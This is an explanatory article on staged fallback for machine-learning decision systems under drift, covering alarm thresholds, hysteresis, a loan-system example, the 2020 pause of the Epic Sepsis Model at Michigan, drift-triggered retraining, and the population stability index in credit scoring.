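# Staged fallback for AI decision systems under drift: thresholds, fallback levels and signs of model instability

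## Drift, alarm thresholds and fallback levels

A decision system consists of a machine-learning model and the rules and people that turn its outputs into actions. A bank's loan system, for example, contains a model that estimates how likely an applicant is to default, a rule that rejects applicants above a certain estimated risk, and loan officers who decide the remaining cases. The model is trained on past cases and stays reliable only while new cases resemble them in the ways that matter. Drift is a change, after deployment, in the data a model receives or in the relation between those data and the outcomes. Repairing a model that has drifted takes time, and applications keep arriving. Staged fallback reduces the system's automated authority in predefined steps during this period and restores it once monitoring readings improve.

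An AI decision system with staged fallback measures a signal and compares it with a threshold, the value that triggers a predefined action. If the signal crosses the threshold, the system moves to a fallback level, an operating mode with less automated authority than normal. Staff then check whether the alarm was right and what caused it, and the system returns to its earlier level when a stated condition holds. Published work covers the early steps far better than the late ones. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources and sorts the monitoring techniques into six stages, from defining a metric to responding to a fault. The response stage contains only two techniques, blocking unacceptable outputs and automated retraining. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 report no formal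 evaluation and nine report a formal evaluation in live production.

### Kinds of drift

Write X for what the lender knows about an applicant (income, debts, years in the job) and Y for the outcome, default or repayment. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination, and it splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) is the mix of applicants. P(Y | X) is the chance of default for an applicant with given details, which the model estimates.

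In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose the lender starts to advertise at universities. Applicants become younger and poorer, but an applicant with a given income and debts defaults as often as before. The model can still make errors because its training data included few applicants like these.

In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes. For example, after energy prices jump, households default more often than households with the same income and debts did last year, though their applications may look no different.

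Describing a change in base rates requires splitting the joint distribution the other way, as P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X | Y). In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the overall share of defaulters, P(Y), changes, but the profiles of defaulters and repayers, P(X | Y), stay the same. Suppose a recession raises the default rate from 4% to 8%, and an applicant profile is three times as common among defaulters as among repayers. The odds of default for that profile rise from 3 × 4/96 to 3 × 8/92, which raises the probability of default from about 11% to about 21%. A pure change in base rates therefore changes P(Y | X) as well, and a model that still returns 11% is out of date.

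These are idealised types. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) links covariate shift to problems in which the features cause the outcome, and label shift to problems in which the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Lending looks more like the first kind, so a recession will rarely produce pure label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, object that neither assumption can be verified and that both are often unrealistic. In an epidemic, for example, the prevalence of a disease changes, and mutations may change its symptoms too. Terminology also varies. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, call any change in P(X, Y) "concept drift", a change in P(Y | X) "real" drift, and a change in P(X) alone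 "virtual" drift.

Drift also differs in speed. Khan and Sadaoui distinguish sudden drift, such as the change in consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, from gradual and incremental drift, and from recurring drift, such as holiday spending. Slow drift is harder to catch early. In a test on images with artificial drift, the controller in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) took about a quarter longer to detect drift that built up slowly than a sudden change, and about a quarter longer to recover from it.

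### Harmful shifts and doubtful cases

Drift need not do any damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore compare the model's error on data like its training data, R_S, with its error on live data, R_T, and count a shift as harmful only if

R_T > R_S + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the operator sets in advance, for instance five percentage points. In one experiment they trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones. Only one of the distortions, a geometric displacement of the digit, was consistently harmful, although to the human eye it was arguably the mildest. A monitor that reacts to any change in P(X) has no way to make that distinction.

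A model's error rate can rise when the default rate changes, even if the model classifies defaulters and repayers as well as before. If a model catches 70% of defaulters and correctly passes 95% of repayers, it errs on 6.0% of applicants at a default rate of 4% and on 8.0% at a default rate of 12%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that common drift detectors can raise an alarm on such a change alone. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm would be correct because the lender is making more mistakes, but the remedy may be a new cut-off rather than a new model.

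A doubtful case differs from a doubtful model. An applicant whose estimated default risk is right at the lender's cut-off is a doubtful case. Even an excellent model produces such cases every day, and lenders usually pass them to a loan officer. A model is doubtful when its estimates no longer match the outcomes over many cases, even though each case may look normal. If the model assigns a 3% risk to applicants who in fact default 9% of the time, every one of them looks like an easy approval, and a rule that refers only borderline applicants to staff will let them all through. Detecting this mismatch takes a signal computed over many cases.

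### False alarms, missed shifts and delay

The best signal for a drift alarm is the model's error against labels, the true outcomes. Loan labels arrive months or years late, so in the meantime a lender can watch an instability proxy, a quantity that needs no labels and should rise when the model becomes unreliable. Khan and Sadaoui note that detectors based on the data distribution work without labels and can detect changes before performance suffers, but raise more false alarms. These detectors can also miss changes in P(Y | X) that leave P(X) unchanged.

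An operator who raises the alarm threshold gets fewer false alarms but detects real drift later. A hypothetical lender makes 5,000 loans a week and, based on the model's scores, expects 100 of these borrowers to miss their first payment. Its weekly reading is the number who actually miss it divided by 100. If nothing has changed, the reading should be 1.00, but chance alone moves it by about 0.10 in a typical week. An alarm at readings above 1.20 will then go off falsely a little more than once a year, and an alarm above 1.30 roughly once a decade.

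If the true ratio rises to 1.25, the lower threshold detects the shift after about a week and a half on average, and the higher one after a little over three weeks. If the ratio rises only to 1.10, the higher threshold takes about eight months, so in practice it misses the shift. The lender must also add to these delays the month before a first payment falls due. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a theoretical result with the same pattern, in which the expected delay in detecting a harmful shift depends inversely on how much the shift raises the model's loss.

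Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on fresh data every month, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that a standard test stayed within its 10% false alarm rate when they ran it once, but soon exceeded that rate when they repeated it as data came in. Their own method computes an upper confidence bound for the error on the original data. After each new batch, it also computes a lower confidence bound for the live error that is valid at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than ε, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit δ, however often the operator checks.

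The guarantee makes the method less sensitive. In their simulation, with 1,000 labelled cases from the original data, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured error. With a tolerance of five points, even the cautious estimate of live error had to exceed the measured error by about 7.5 points before the method raised an alarm. The method also needs true labels, though they may arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise caps the probability of a false alarm first, then tries to shorten the time to a correct one.

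The choice of threshold matters less if an operator uses more than one. The Early Drift Detection Method, one of the detectors that Khan and Sadaoui describe, tracks the number of cases between successive errors, which shrinks as a model gets worse. It adds two standard deviations to the average gap and divides the sum by the highest value that sum has reached. If the ratio falls below 0.95, the method issues a warning and starts to store recent cases. If it falls below 0.90, the method declares drift and resets the model, which can then learn from the stored cases. The response thus grows with the strength of the signal, and fallback levels apply the same principle to how much authority the model has to make decisions.

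### A loan system with four levels

The invented lender can use its weekly reading to move between four levels. All the numbers are for illustration.

| Level | Entry threshold | Permitted actions | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic decision | Normal operation | The model approves or refuses every application | None needed |
| 2. Clear cases only | Reading above 1.20 | The model decides applications with an estimated default risk below 2% or above 30%; loan officers decide the rest | Four readings in a row below 1.10 |
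| 3. Human approval | Reading above 1.50 | The model recommends; a loan officer decides every application | Four readings in a row below 1.35, and a check of the model's recommendations against the officers' decisions |
| 4. Model off | Reading above 2.00 | A fixed rule approves existing customers with no missed payment in a year and repayments below 30% of income; all others wait | A new or revalidated model, and written approval from the head of credit risk |

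Level 2 still relies on the model to identify clear cases, so it suits mild drift. A badly drifted model may be confident but wrong, so at level 3 it makes no decisions. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) recommends a similar automatic switch that sends more cases to people as soon as a drift alert arrives, provided that staff can handle them. The fixed rule at level 4 rejects many good borrowers, but the lender can predict its decisions.

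Leaving a level and returning to it need different thresholds so that small fluctuations don't make the system switch back and forth. Suppose seven weekly readings are 1.18, 1.22, 1.19, 1.21, 1.17, 1.23 and 1.19. With a single threshold at 1.20, the system would switch between levels 1 and 2 six times, and loan officers would get a pile of applications every other Monday and none in between. Yet chance could explain all the variation in these readings. Under the rules in the table, the system moves to level 2 in the second week and stays there.

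This arrangement, with a stricter threshold for returning to a higher level than for leaving it, is called hysteresis. If noise never moves a reading by more than e in either direction, and the two thresholds lie more than 2e apart, then a constant true value cannot produce both a reading above the upper threshold and a reading below the lower one. The lender's noise has no such fixed limit, so the table also requires four good readings in a row. If the true ratio is still 1.20, a single reading falls below 1.10 about one time in six, but four in a row do so less than one time in a thousand. The drawback is that a lender whose ratio has gone back to 1.00 will wait six or seven weeks on average before level 1 resumes.

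Recent proposals for AI agents also set different thresholds for leaving a state and returning to it. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a system of agents for scientific research, shows how a shared threshold lets small estimation errors flip the system repeatedly between a generic and a specialised mode, and it separates the two thresholds to stop this. In *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), a system leaves its "Safe" state when a reliability score falls to 85 and returns at 88. If the score falls below 50, the system enters the lowest level, and only a person can restore operation.

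The return conditions for the lower levels can be misleading because the weekly reading may improve even when the model has not. This can happen once loan officers make the decisions, since they may refuse applicants whom the model wrongly rates as safe. The lender should therefore keep the model running silently at levels 3 and 4 and compare its scores with the officers' decisions and the loan outcomes. This comparison is still incomplete, because the lender cannot observe whether refused applicants would have repaid.

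Changing the fallback level does not repair the underlying problem, which requires a separate decision. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes a procedure that uses the drift monitor, the delay in the labels and stored evaluation results to choose between retraining the model, alerting staff and restoring an earlier version.

### Simplex and assured autonomy

Control engineers have long backed up a complex controller with a simple, trusted one. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented this design, called Simplex, as a way to upgrade control software safely while it runs. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based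 on the well-understood control laws of the older 747, can keep stable.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents that place orders, route vehicles or allocate hospital resources. In its signal-trigger-action loop, a breach of a hard threshold restricts the actions the system may take. If the breach persists, the system reverts to a conservative policy. If the risk stays high, a human must authorise each action. The signals include the remaining distance to a safety limit, the rate of near misses and signs that a queue is becoming unstable. The operator sets the thresholds by weighing missed detections, false alarms and delay against the workload of the human reviewers. At every escalation, the system logs its state, the trigger, the action and the reason.

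Dai and colleagues call their article conceptual and offer the architecture as a blueprint and a research agenda. In the loan example, a higher reading leads to a lower level at once, whereas escalation in their loop depends mostly on how long the breach lasts. Waiting to see whether a breach persists filters out noise, but it also gives a sudden and severe failure more time to do harm, so a practical system would probably need both kinds of trigger.

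The inventory and loan systems also use their fallback steps in a different sequence. In the inventory example, a factory supplies a distribution centre, and one of the signals is how much orders vary relative to customer demand. When a signal breaches its threshold, the system switches to a simple rule that refills stock to a set level, and human authorisation is required only if breaches persist. The loan system turns to human review first and uses its fixed rule last. Both sequences can be right, because a distribution centre loses little by following a crude ordering rule for a week, while a lender that used a crude rule to assess applicants for a week would turn away good customers.

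## A sepsis alert switched off during the pandemic

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital took the Epic Sepsis Model from normal operation to a full stop in one step. The model is an AI system that the health-records company Epic Systems supplies to hundreds of US hospitals. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. At Michigan a score of 6 set off an alert on the ward.

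Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, told Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses reported a rise in alerts to levels that felt untenable. Three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived, the hospital's governing committee for clinical AI decided to switch off the alert. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and attribute them to the change in patients. They write that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is concept drift, because a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often came from a virus. The mix of patients also changed.

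The letter doesn't mention any limit on the number of alerts or errors that the hospital had set in advance. The score of 6 was a threshold for individual patients, and it would have kept producing alerts no matter how many were wrong. The letter also gives no condition for switching the alerts back on.

### Alert volume at 24 hospitals

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the nurses' impression matched the number of alerts. They collected the model's scores from November 2019 to late April 2020 at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, and aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, at most once per patient per day. The table gives some of their weekly figures for all the hospitals combined.

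| Week starting, in days from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of patients fell by 35% while daily alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many low-risk patients and would by itself have raised the share of patients with an alert. But even if the absent patients had produced no alerts, the remaining 6,634 would have produced only 953 a day, an alert for 14% of them. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker or whom the model scored wrongly.

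A simple alarm on the share of patients with an alert would have worked here. The share stayed at 9% or 10% in the eight weeks before the first case, so a threshold of 12% would have triggered in the third week of the pandemic, up to two weeks before Michigan paused its alerts. But such a threshold is easy to pick in hindsight, and the pooled figures are smoother than those of any one hospital. Wong and colleagues found a fairly consistent rise at the larger hospitals and a much more mixed pattern at the smaller ones.

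### Sicker patients or a failing model

The alert count is a proxy for model instability, but it can't show why alerts have risen. If 40 of 1,000 patients are developing sepsis, and the model alerts staff to 60% of them and to 7% of the others, it produces 24 correct alerts and 67 false ones. Alerts then cover about 9% of patients, as they did in the hospitals before the pandemic. If the total rose to 210, the count alone wouldn't show how many of the extra alerts were correct.

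If the model works as before, 264 patients must be developing sepsis, and about 75% of the alerts are correct. If the number of sepsis patients is still 40 and the model still finds 24 of them, only 11% of the alerts are correct. A doctor could easily tell which is true by reviewing the charts of 100 patients with alerts. To find out whether the model also misses more patients, the doctor would have to review a second sample, drawn from patients without alerts.

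The extra alerts may reflect both sicker patients and a less reliable model. Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of COVID-19 inpatients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many patients were in danger. Epic told Healthcare IT News, for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a setting tuned to miss few cases also picks up patients who are deteriorating without becoming septic. Comparing patients with the same score before and during the pandemic helps separate the two explanations. If one in ten patients with a score of 10 developed sepsis before the pandemic and one in ten still does, the extra alerts mostly reflect sicker patients. If the figure has dropped to one in thirty, a score of 10 no longer indicates the same risk. Making the comparison separately for patients with and without COVID-19 would show whether the problem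 is confined to one group.

Labels can also reveal a slower decline that alert counts could hide. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. In an illustrative group of 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in its original period. The total number of alerts rose by only six because the missed case offset one of the extra false alarms.

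Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study cannot settle the letter's claim that the alerts were spurious. They add that even accurate alerts may have been little use, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infection. A hospital could therefore have good reason to pause a model that still predicted well. The labels used to judge alerts also need care, because definitions of sepsis vary and a correct alert looks false in the records if it leads to treatment that prevents sepsis.

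### The cost of switching off

It is uncertain how much benefit patients lose when a hospital turns off its sepsis alerts. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that research had not shown such systems to reliably improve outcomes. But in the meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, the risk of death across 18 studies was 19% lower with an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). This association may not be causal, the studies covered a variety of systems, and results from emergency departments may not apply to wards.

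*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations from before the pandemic, 7% of them with sepsis. Epic replied that, on its own reading of the data, the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, or about 7% of the sepsis cases.

The loss may be larger once staff rely on the alerts. Finlayson and colleagues cite radiologists who relied too much on software for reading mammograms and became worse at spotting disease. Nurses who have learned to wait for the sepsis alert may likewise check less often for early signs, so if the alerts suddenly stop, the ward could do worse than it did before it had the model. At the least, the hospital should tell every shift that the alerts have stopped and schedule manual checks.

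### Possible levels between on and off

The following levels show how Michigan could have reduced the model's role in steps. Both the levels and their numbers are invented for illustration.

| Level | Entry condition | Use of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal | None | A score of 6 sends an alert to the patient's nurse |
| 2. Restricted | More than 12% of patients have an alert in one week | Patients without COVID-19 have alerts as before; a central team reviews the others twice a day and calls the ward if needed |
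| 3. Silent | More than 18% have an alert, or fewer than 15% of reviewed alerts are correct | No alerts reach the wards; the central team checks the highest scores and a random sample of the rest |
| 4. Off | Essential inputs are missing, or the central team cannot keep up | Staff screen every patient by hand at fixed times |

With the pooled figures from the 24 hospitals, this plan would have reached level 2 in the third week and level 3 in the fourth, so the wards would have lost their alerts at about the time Michigan paused its own. False alarms would have fallen sooner, and there would have been reviewed cases to show what had gone wrong. But the plan needs a central team, and a hospital in the first wave of a pandemic might not have had the staff for one.

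Raising the score that triggers an alert would be easier. Epic expects each hospital to set that score itself, balancing missed cases against false alarms. But a higher cut-off does not fix a model that scores one group of patients too high, and it can cause the model to miss true cases in the other groups. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that, with a cut-off of 25, the model still produced six false alerts for each correct one and missed 38% of the 1,049 hospitalisations with sepsis.

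Hospitals also need to choose the manual checks at level 4 carefully. Before AI models, many used the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome, which include temperature, heart rate and breathing rate. COVID-19 disturbs all three, so these criteria would probably have produced too many alarms for the same reason as the model. A fallback rule protects patients only if it does not depend on the input that has stopped being informative.

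### Retraining triggered by drift

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a different response: detecting a shift, retraining the model and keeping it running. They used the records of 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data up to 2018 and simulated its use on data from 2019 and 2020, so no clinician acted on its predictions.

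Their shift test needs no labels. Instead of comparing all 91 inputs directly, it runs earlier and recent patients through a classifier trained on the earlier data and compares the two sets of outputs. The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2 E[k(s, t)]

Here s and s′ are outputs for two earlier patients, t and t′ are outputs for two recent ones, E is an average, and k measures how similar two outputs are. If nothing has changed, outputs are as similar across the two groups as within them, and the expression is zero. A statistical test gives a P value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Like other label-free detectors, the test can miss concept drift, but at Michigan the scores rose, so it would probably have raised an alarm.

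Whether Subasri and colleagues detected a shift depended on the length of the comparison period. They found no significant shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but a rolling 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, the month Michigan paused its alerts. The test also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two common blood tests, which coincided with worse predictions for some patients, especially those with respiratory disease. But it found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a heart test.

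Retraining after a detected shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings were a P value threshold of .01, a test sample of 1,000 hospital encounters and retraining on the previous 60 days of data. Longer training periods led to overfitting and made the model lose patterns it had learned earlier.

Subasri and colleagues report that during the pandemic the updated model beat an unchanged one by 0.44 in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. This figure should be treated with caution. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance, yet the study reports values between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main diagnostic groups. The settings also seem to have been chosen on the same 18 months of data used to measure the result, which would inflate it. In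 addition, a daily test at the .01 level gives a false signal on five or six days in 18 months even when nothing changes, and each could start an unnecessary retraining.

The method would have been little help to Michigan in April 2020. Four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission, more than half of a 60-day training window would still have predated the pandemic, and the latest outcomes would have been missing. Michigan was also using a vendor's proprietary model, which a hospital cannot simply retrain. Subasri and colleagues warn that their settings need retuning elsewhere and that repeated updating can create feedback loops. They call for trials on new patients before anyone relies on the method.

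### Checks before return to service

A fall in alerts is poor evidence that a paused model is fit to return, because the count may drop when the wave of patients ends even if the fault remains. The count may also stay high permanently if the hospital now treats sicker people. The first step is to find the cause. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology, treats retraining as one option after such an investigation. It calls for a responsible person to approve each update and for a plan for restoring the previous version. According to *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, a hospital that changes a model should repeat every test it ran before first using it.

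The model should then run silently on current patients. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends such a phase before a first deployment to check whether the data arrive on time, whether predicted risks match outcomes and how many alerts staff would receive. The same checks are useful before a model is switched back on. Because staff see no alerts during a silent run, the alerts cannot prompt treatment that changes the outcomes. The data from the 24 hospitals extend to six weeks after the first case, which suggests that Michigan's model kept scoring patients after the alerts stopped.

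A silent run must continue until it includes enough sepsis cases. With 100 cases, the hospital can estimate the share the model catches to within about ten percentage points. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, reaching 100 cases takes around 1,400 hospitalisations, and more if the hospital wants separate results for patients with COVID-19. Results from other hospitals are no substitute. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's performance varied across nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022.

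### Hospital and FDA documents

Newer hospital procedures include more of these steps. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework used at Stanford Health Care. Each monitoring plan lists the metrics, when to review them, who must act when a metric changes and what action to take. The results inform decisions to update, modify or retire a system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template for clinical oversight in which staff track alert rates and clusters of cases where clinicians overrule the AI. They review both weekly or monthly, and again after an incident or a sudden change in performance.

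Numerical limits for pausing a system are harder to find. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that departments define warning and stop thresholds and suspend use temporarily when safety is at risk, but leaves the values to them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) what triggers closer evaluation of an AI device and how users define and respond to declining performance. It invited answers until 1 December 2025 and stated that the document was neither draft nor final guidance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a post-deployment monitoring plan.

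## The population stability index in credit scoring

Banks have had a numerical limit for drift since at least 1994, though such limits are rare in hospitals. The limit applies to the population stability index (PSI), which compares the people a bank scores today with the people whose data it used to build its model. The model is usually a scorecard, a logistic regression that gives points for attributes such as income or number of credit cards and converts the total into a probability of default.

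A bank can calculate the PSI from attributes or scores alone, which it has on the day a customer applies. Defaults take much longer to appear. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition of default as three missed payments within 12 months.

### Formula and worked example

The bank sorts the customers in its development data by score and divides them into bins, often ten of equal size. It then counts how many current customers fall into each bin. If e is a bin's share of the reference customers and a its share of the current ones, then

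PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e),

summed over all bins. If a bin grows, both factors are positive, and if it shrinks, both are negative. Every change therefore adds to the total. The table shows the calculation for five bins.

| Bin | Reference share e | Current share a | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
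| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Sum | 100% | 100% | | | 0.135 |

The formula equals Σ a ln(a/e) + Σ e ln(e/a). The first sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one distribution is from another, and the second is the divergence in the opposite direction. Adding the two makes the PSI symmetric, so swapping the reference and current customers doesn't change its value.

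The PSI does not show whether customers have become riskier or safer. Suppose the default rates in the five bins are 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. The shift in the table raises the overall default rate from 6.2% to 8.0%. If the current shares were reversed, with 30% in the first bin and 10% in the last, the default rate would fall to 4.4%, but the PSI would still be 0.135.

### The customary bands

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and a value above 0.25 may require a new model. The example falls in the middle band. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace both the index and the bands to E. M. Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. They object that the bands are not tied to a defined size of shift or to sampling error. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the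 population stability index*, note that banks use the bands without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss shifts.

The bands are nevertheless used in commercial software. Alibaba Cloud's *population stability index*, a documentation page for a machine-learning product, gives the same limits of 0.10 and 0.25. Other users act at 0.20, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes as the typical threshold in financial services. That threshold also has no known error rates. At a reading of 0.22, a bank using 0.20 would declare a significant shift, while a bank using 0.25 would only investigate.

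### Sample size

Chance alone raises the PSI above zero. For small changes, ln(a/e) is close to (a − e)/e, so each bin contributes about (a − e)²/e. If N reference customers and M current customers come from the same population, the difference a − e has a variance of e(1 − e)(1/N + 1/M). Dividing by e and summing over B bins gives the expected value without drift:

E[PSI] ≈ (B − 1)(1/N + 1/M)

With ten bins and two samples of 200, the expected index is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, just below the first threshold, even though the population has not changed. With two samples of 10,000, it is about 0.002.

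Yurdakul and Naranjo also derived the distribution of the index around this average. Without drift, the PSI divided by (1/N + 1/M) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. A bank can therefore choose a false alarm rate and calculate the matching threshold. With ten bins, this chi-square variable exceeds 16.9 in 5% of cases and 21.7 in 1%, which gives the following thresholds.

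| Customers in each sample | Expected PSI without drift | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Threshold for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | 0.0043 |
| 100,000 | 0.00018 | 0.00034 | 0.00043 |

With 200 customers in each sample, the index exceeds 0.10 by chance in about 35% of comparisons. With 10,000 in each, a reading of 0.02 almost certainly reflects a real change, even though it is well inside the lowest band.

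Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples from an unchanged population with ten bins and a fixed reference. The PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples of 50 customers, 0.9% of samples of 100, and practically none of 200. They cite real portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers from the public reports of three South African banks. In *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, du Pisanie and Visagie (2020) ran a million simulations at each of four sample sizes between 1,000 and a million, and the PSI never reached 0.10.

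Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a real shift with a true index of 0.10. The PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 customers but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. They regard the 0.03% figure as a failure to detect the shift. This seems too harsh, because a large sample gives a reading close to the true value of 0.10, and under Lewis's bands, that value warrants an investigation rather than a new model. Adjusting the threshold for sample size does not show whether a shift of this size harms the model.

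In the same study, data from a large South African financial provider show how much the choice of threshold matters. In a portfolio of 50 borrowers, five risk categories should have held ten borrowers each but held 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14. The PSI was 0.31, which is red under the fixed bands but green under thresholds adjusted for sample size. In a portfolio of 10,000, twenty categories that should have held 500 borrowers each held between 425 and 600. The PSI was 0.014, which is green under the fixed bands but red under the adjusted thresholds.

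### Significant changes that do no harm

A threshold adjusted for sample size tests whether the population has changed at all, and with enough data the answer is almost always yes. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, another common test for drift, has the same problem. It adds up the shares in each sample from the lowest value to the highest and takes the largest gap between the two running totals, F₁ and F₂:

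D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

For large samples of continuous data, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/N + 1/M), so the critical gap shrinks as the samples grow. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard built on 100,000 customers, half of them men. If men later make up 50.5% of another 100,000, the test gives a P value of 0.15%, and the bank would have to reject the hypothesis that its population is stable, although the PSI is 0.0001.

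Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, found the same problem in a working system. Their three models forecast each product's average daily sales at each location over a week. During March 2022, they compared the models' predictions and up to six input features with the training data, then checked the forecasts against actual sales seven days later. Every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test they reported was highly significant, but none of the shifts mattered operationally, and the forecast errors stayed stable.

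In the largest data set, with 13.5 million values in each sample, a gap of 0.0005 was statistically significant. In another, with 332,000 values, the threshold for significance was 0.0033. On 20 March, predictions in this second data set differed from those in training by 0.065, about twenty times the threshold, without any meaningful loss of accuracy.

Eck and colleagues hoped to find a signal that would warn of falling accuracy, but accuracy never fell, and they had only about one to four weeks of data for each model. Their results are good evidence that a significant test result need not indicate harm, but they can't show whether the test would have given a useful warning before a real failure.

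One remedy is to decide in advance how much change to tolerate. Du Pisanie and Visagie propose measuring it by the largest relative change in any bin. In the five-bin example this is 50%, because the first bin has halved. A bank might set its limit at 20% and choose a lower one for models that could cause larger losses. However, this measure can be unreliable when bins are small. In a simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, an income group with about 3% of customers grew by 0.7 percentage points by chance alone, enough to exceed the 20% limit.

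Potgieter and colleagues combine a tolerance with the sampling distribution of their statistic, Σ (a − e)²/e. The bank sets the tolerance, δ, which is the largest change in any bin's share that it will accept. With their settings, a population whose bins have all moved by δ is rated red in about 5% of samples, and one whose bins have all moved by 2δ is still rated green in about 10%. Their recommended δ shrinks as the sample grows, from four percentage points for 50 borrowers in five categories to 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in twenty. The larger portfolio was once rated red with a PSI of 0.0045, so a bank that wants to ignore trivial changes would need to set δ on business grounds instead.

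The overlap between the two distributions is easier to explain. Du Pisanie and colleagues calculate it by adding up the smaller share from each bin. The overlap in the five-bin example is 85%, so 15% of current customers would have to change bins to restore the original distribution.

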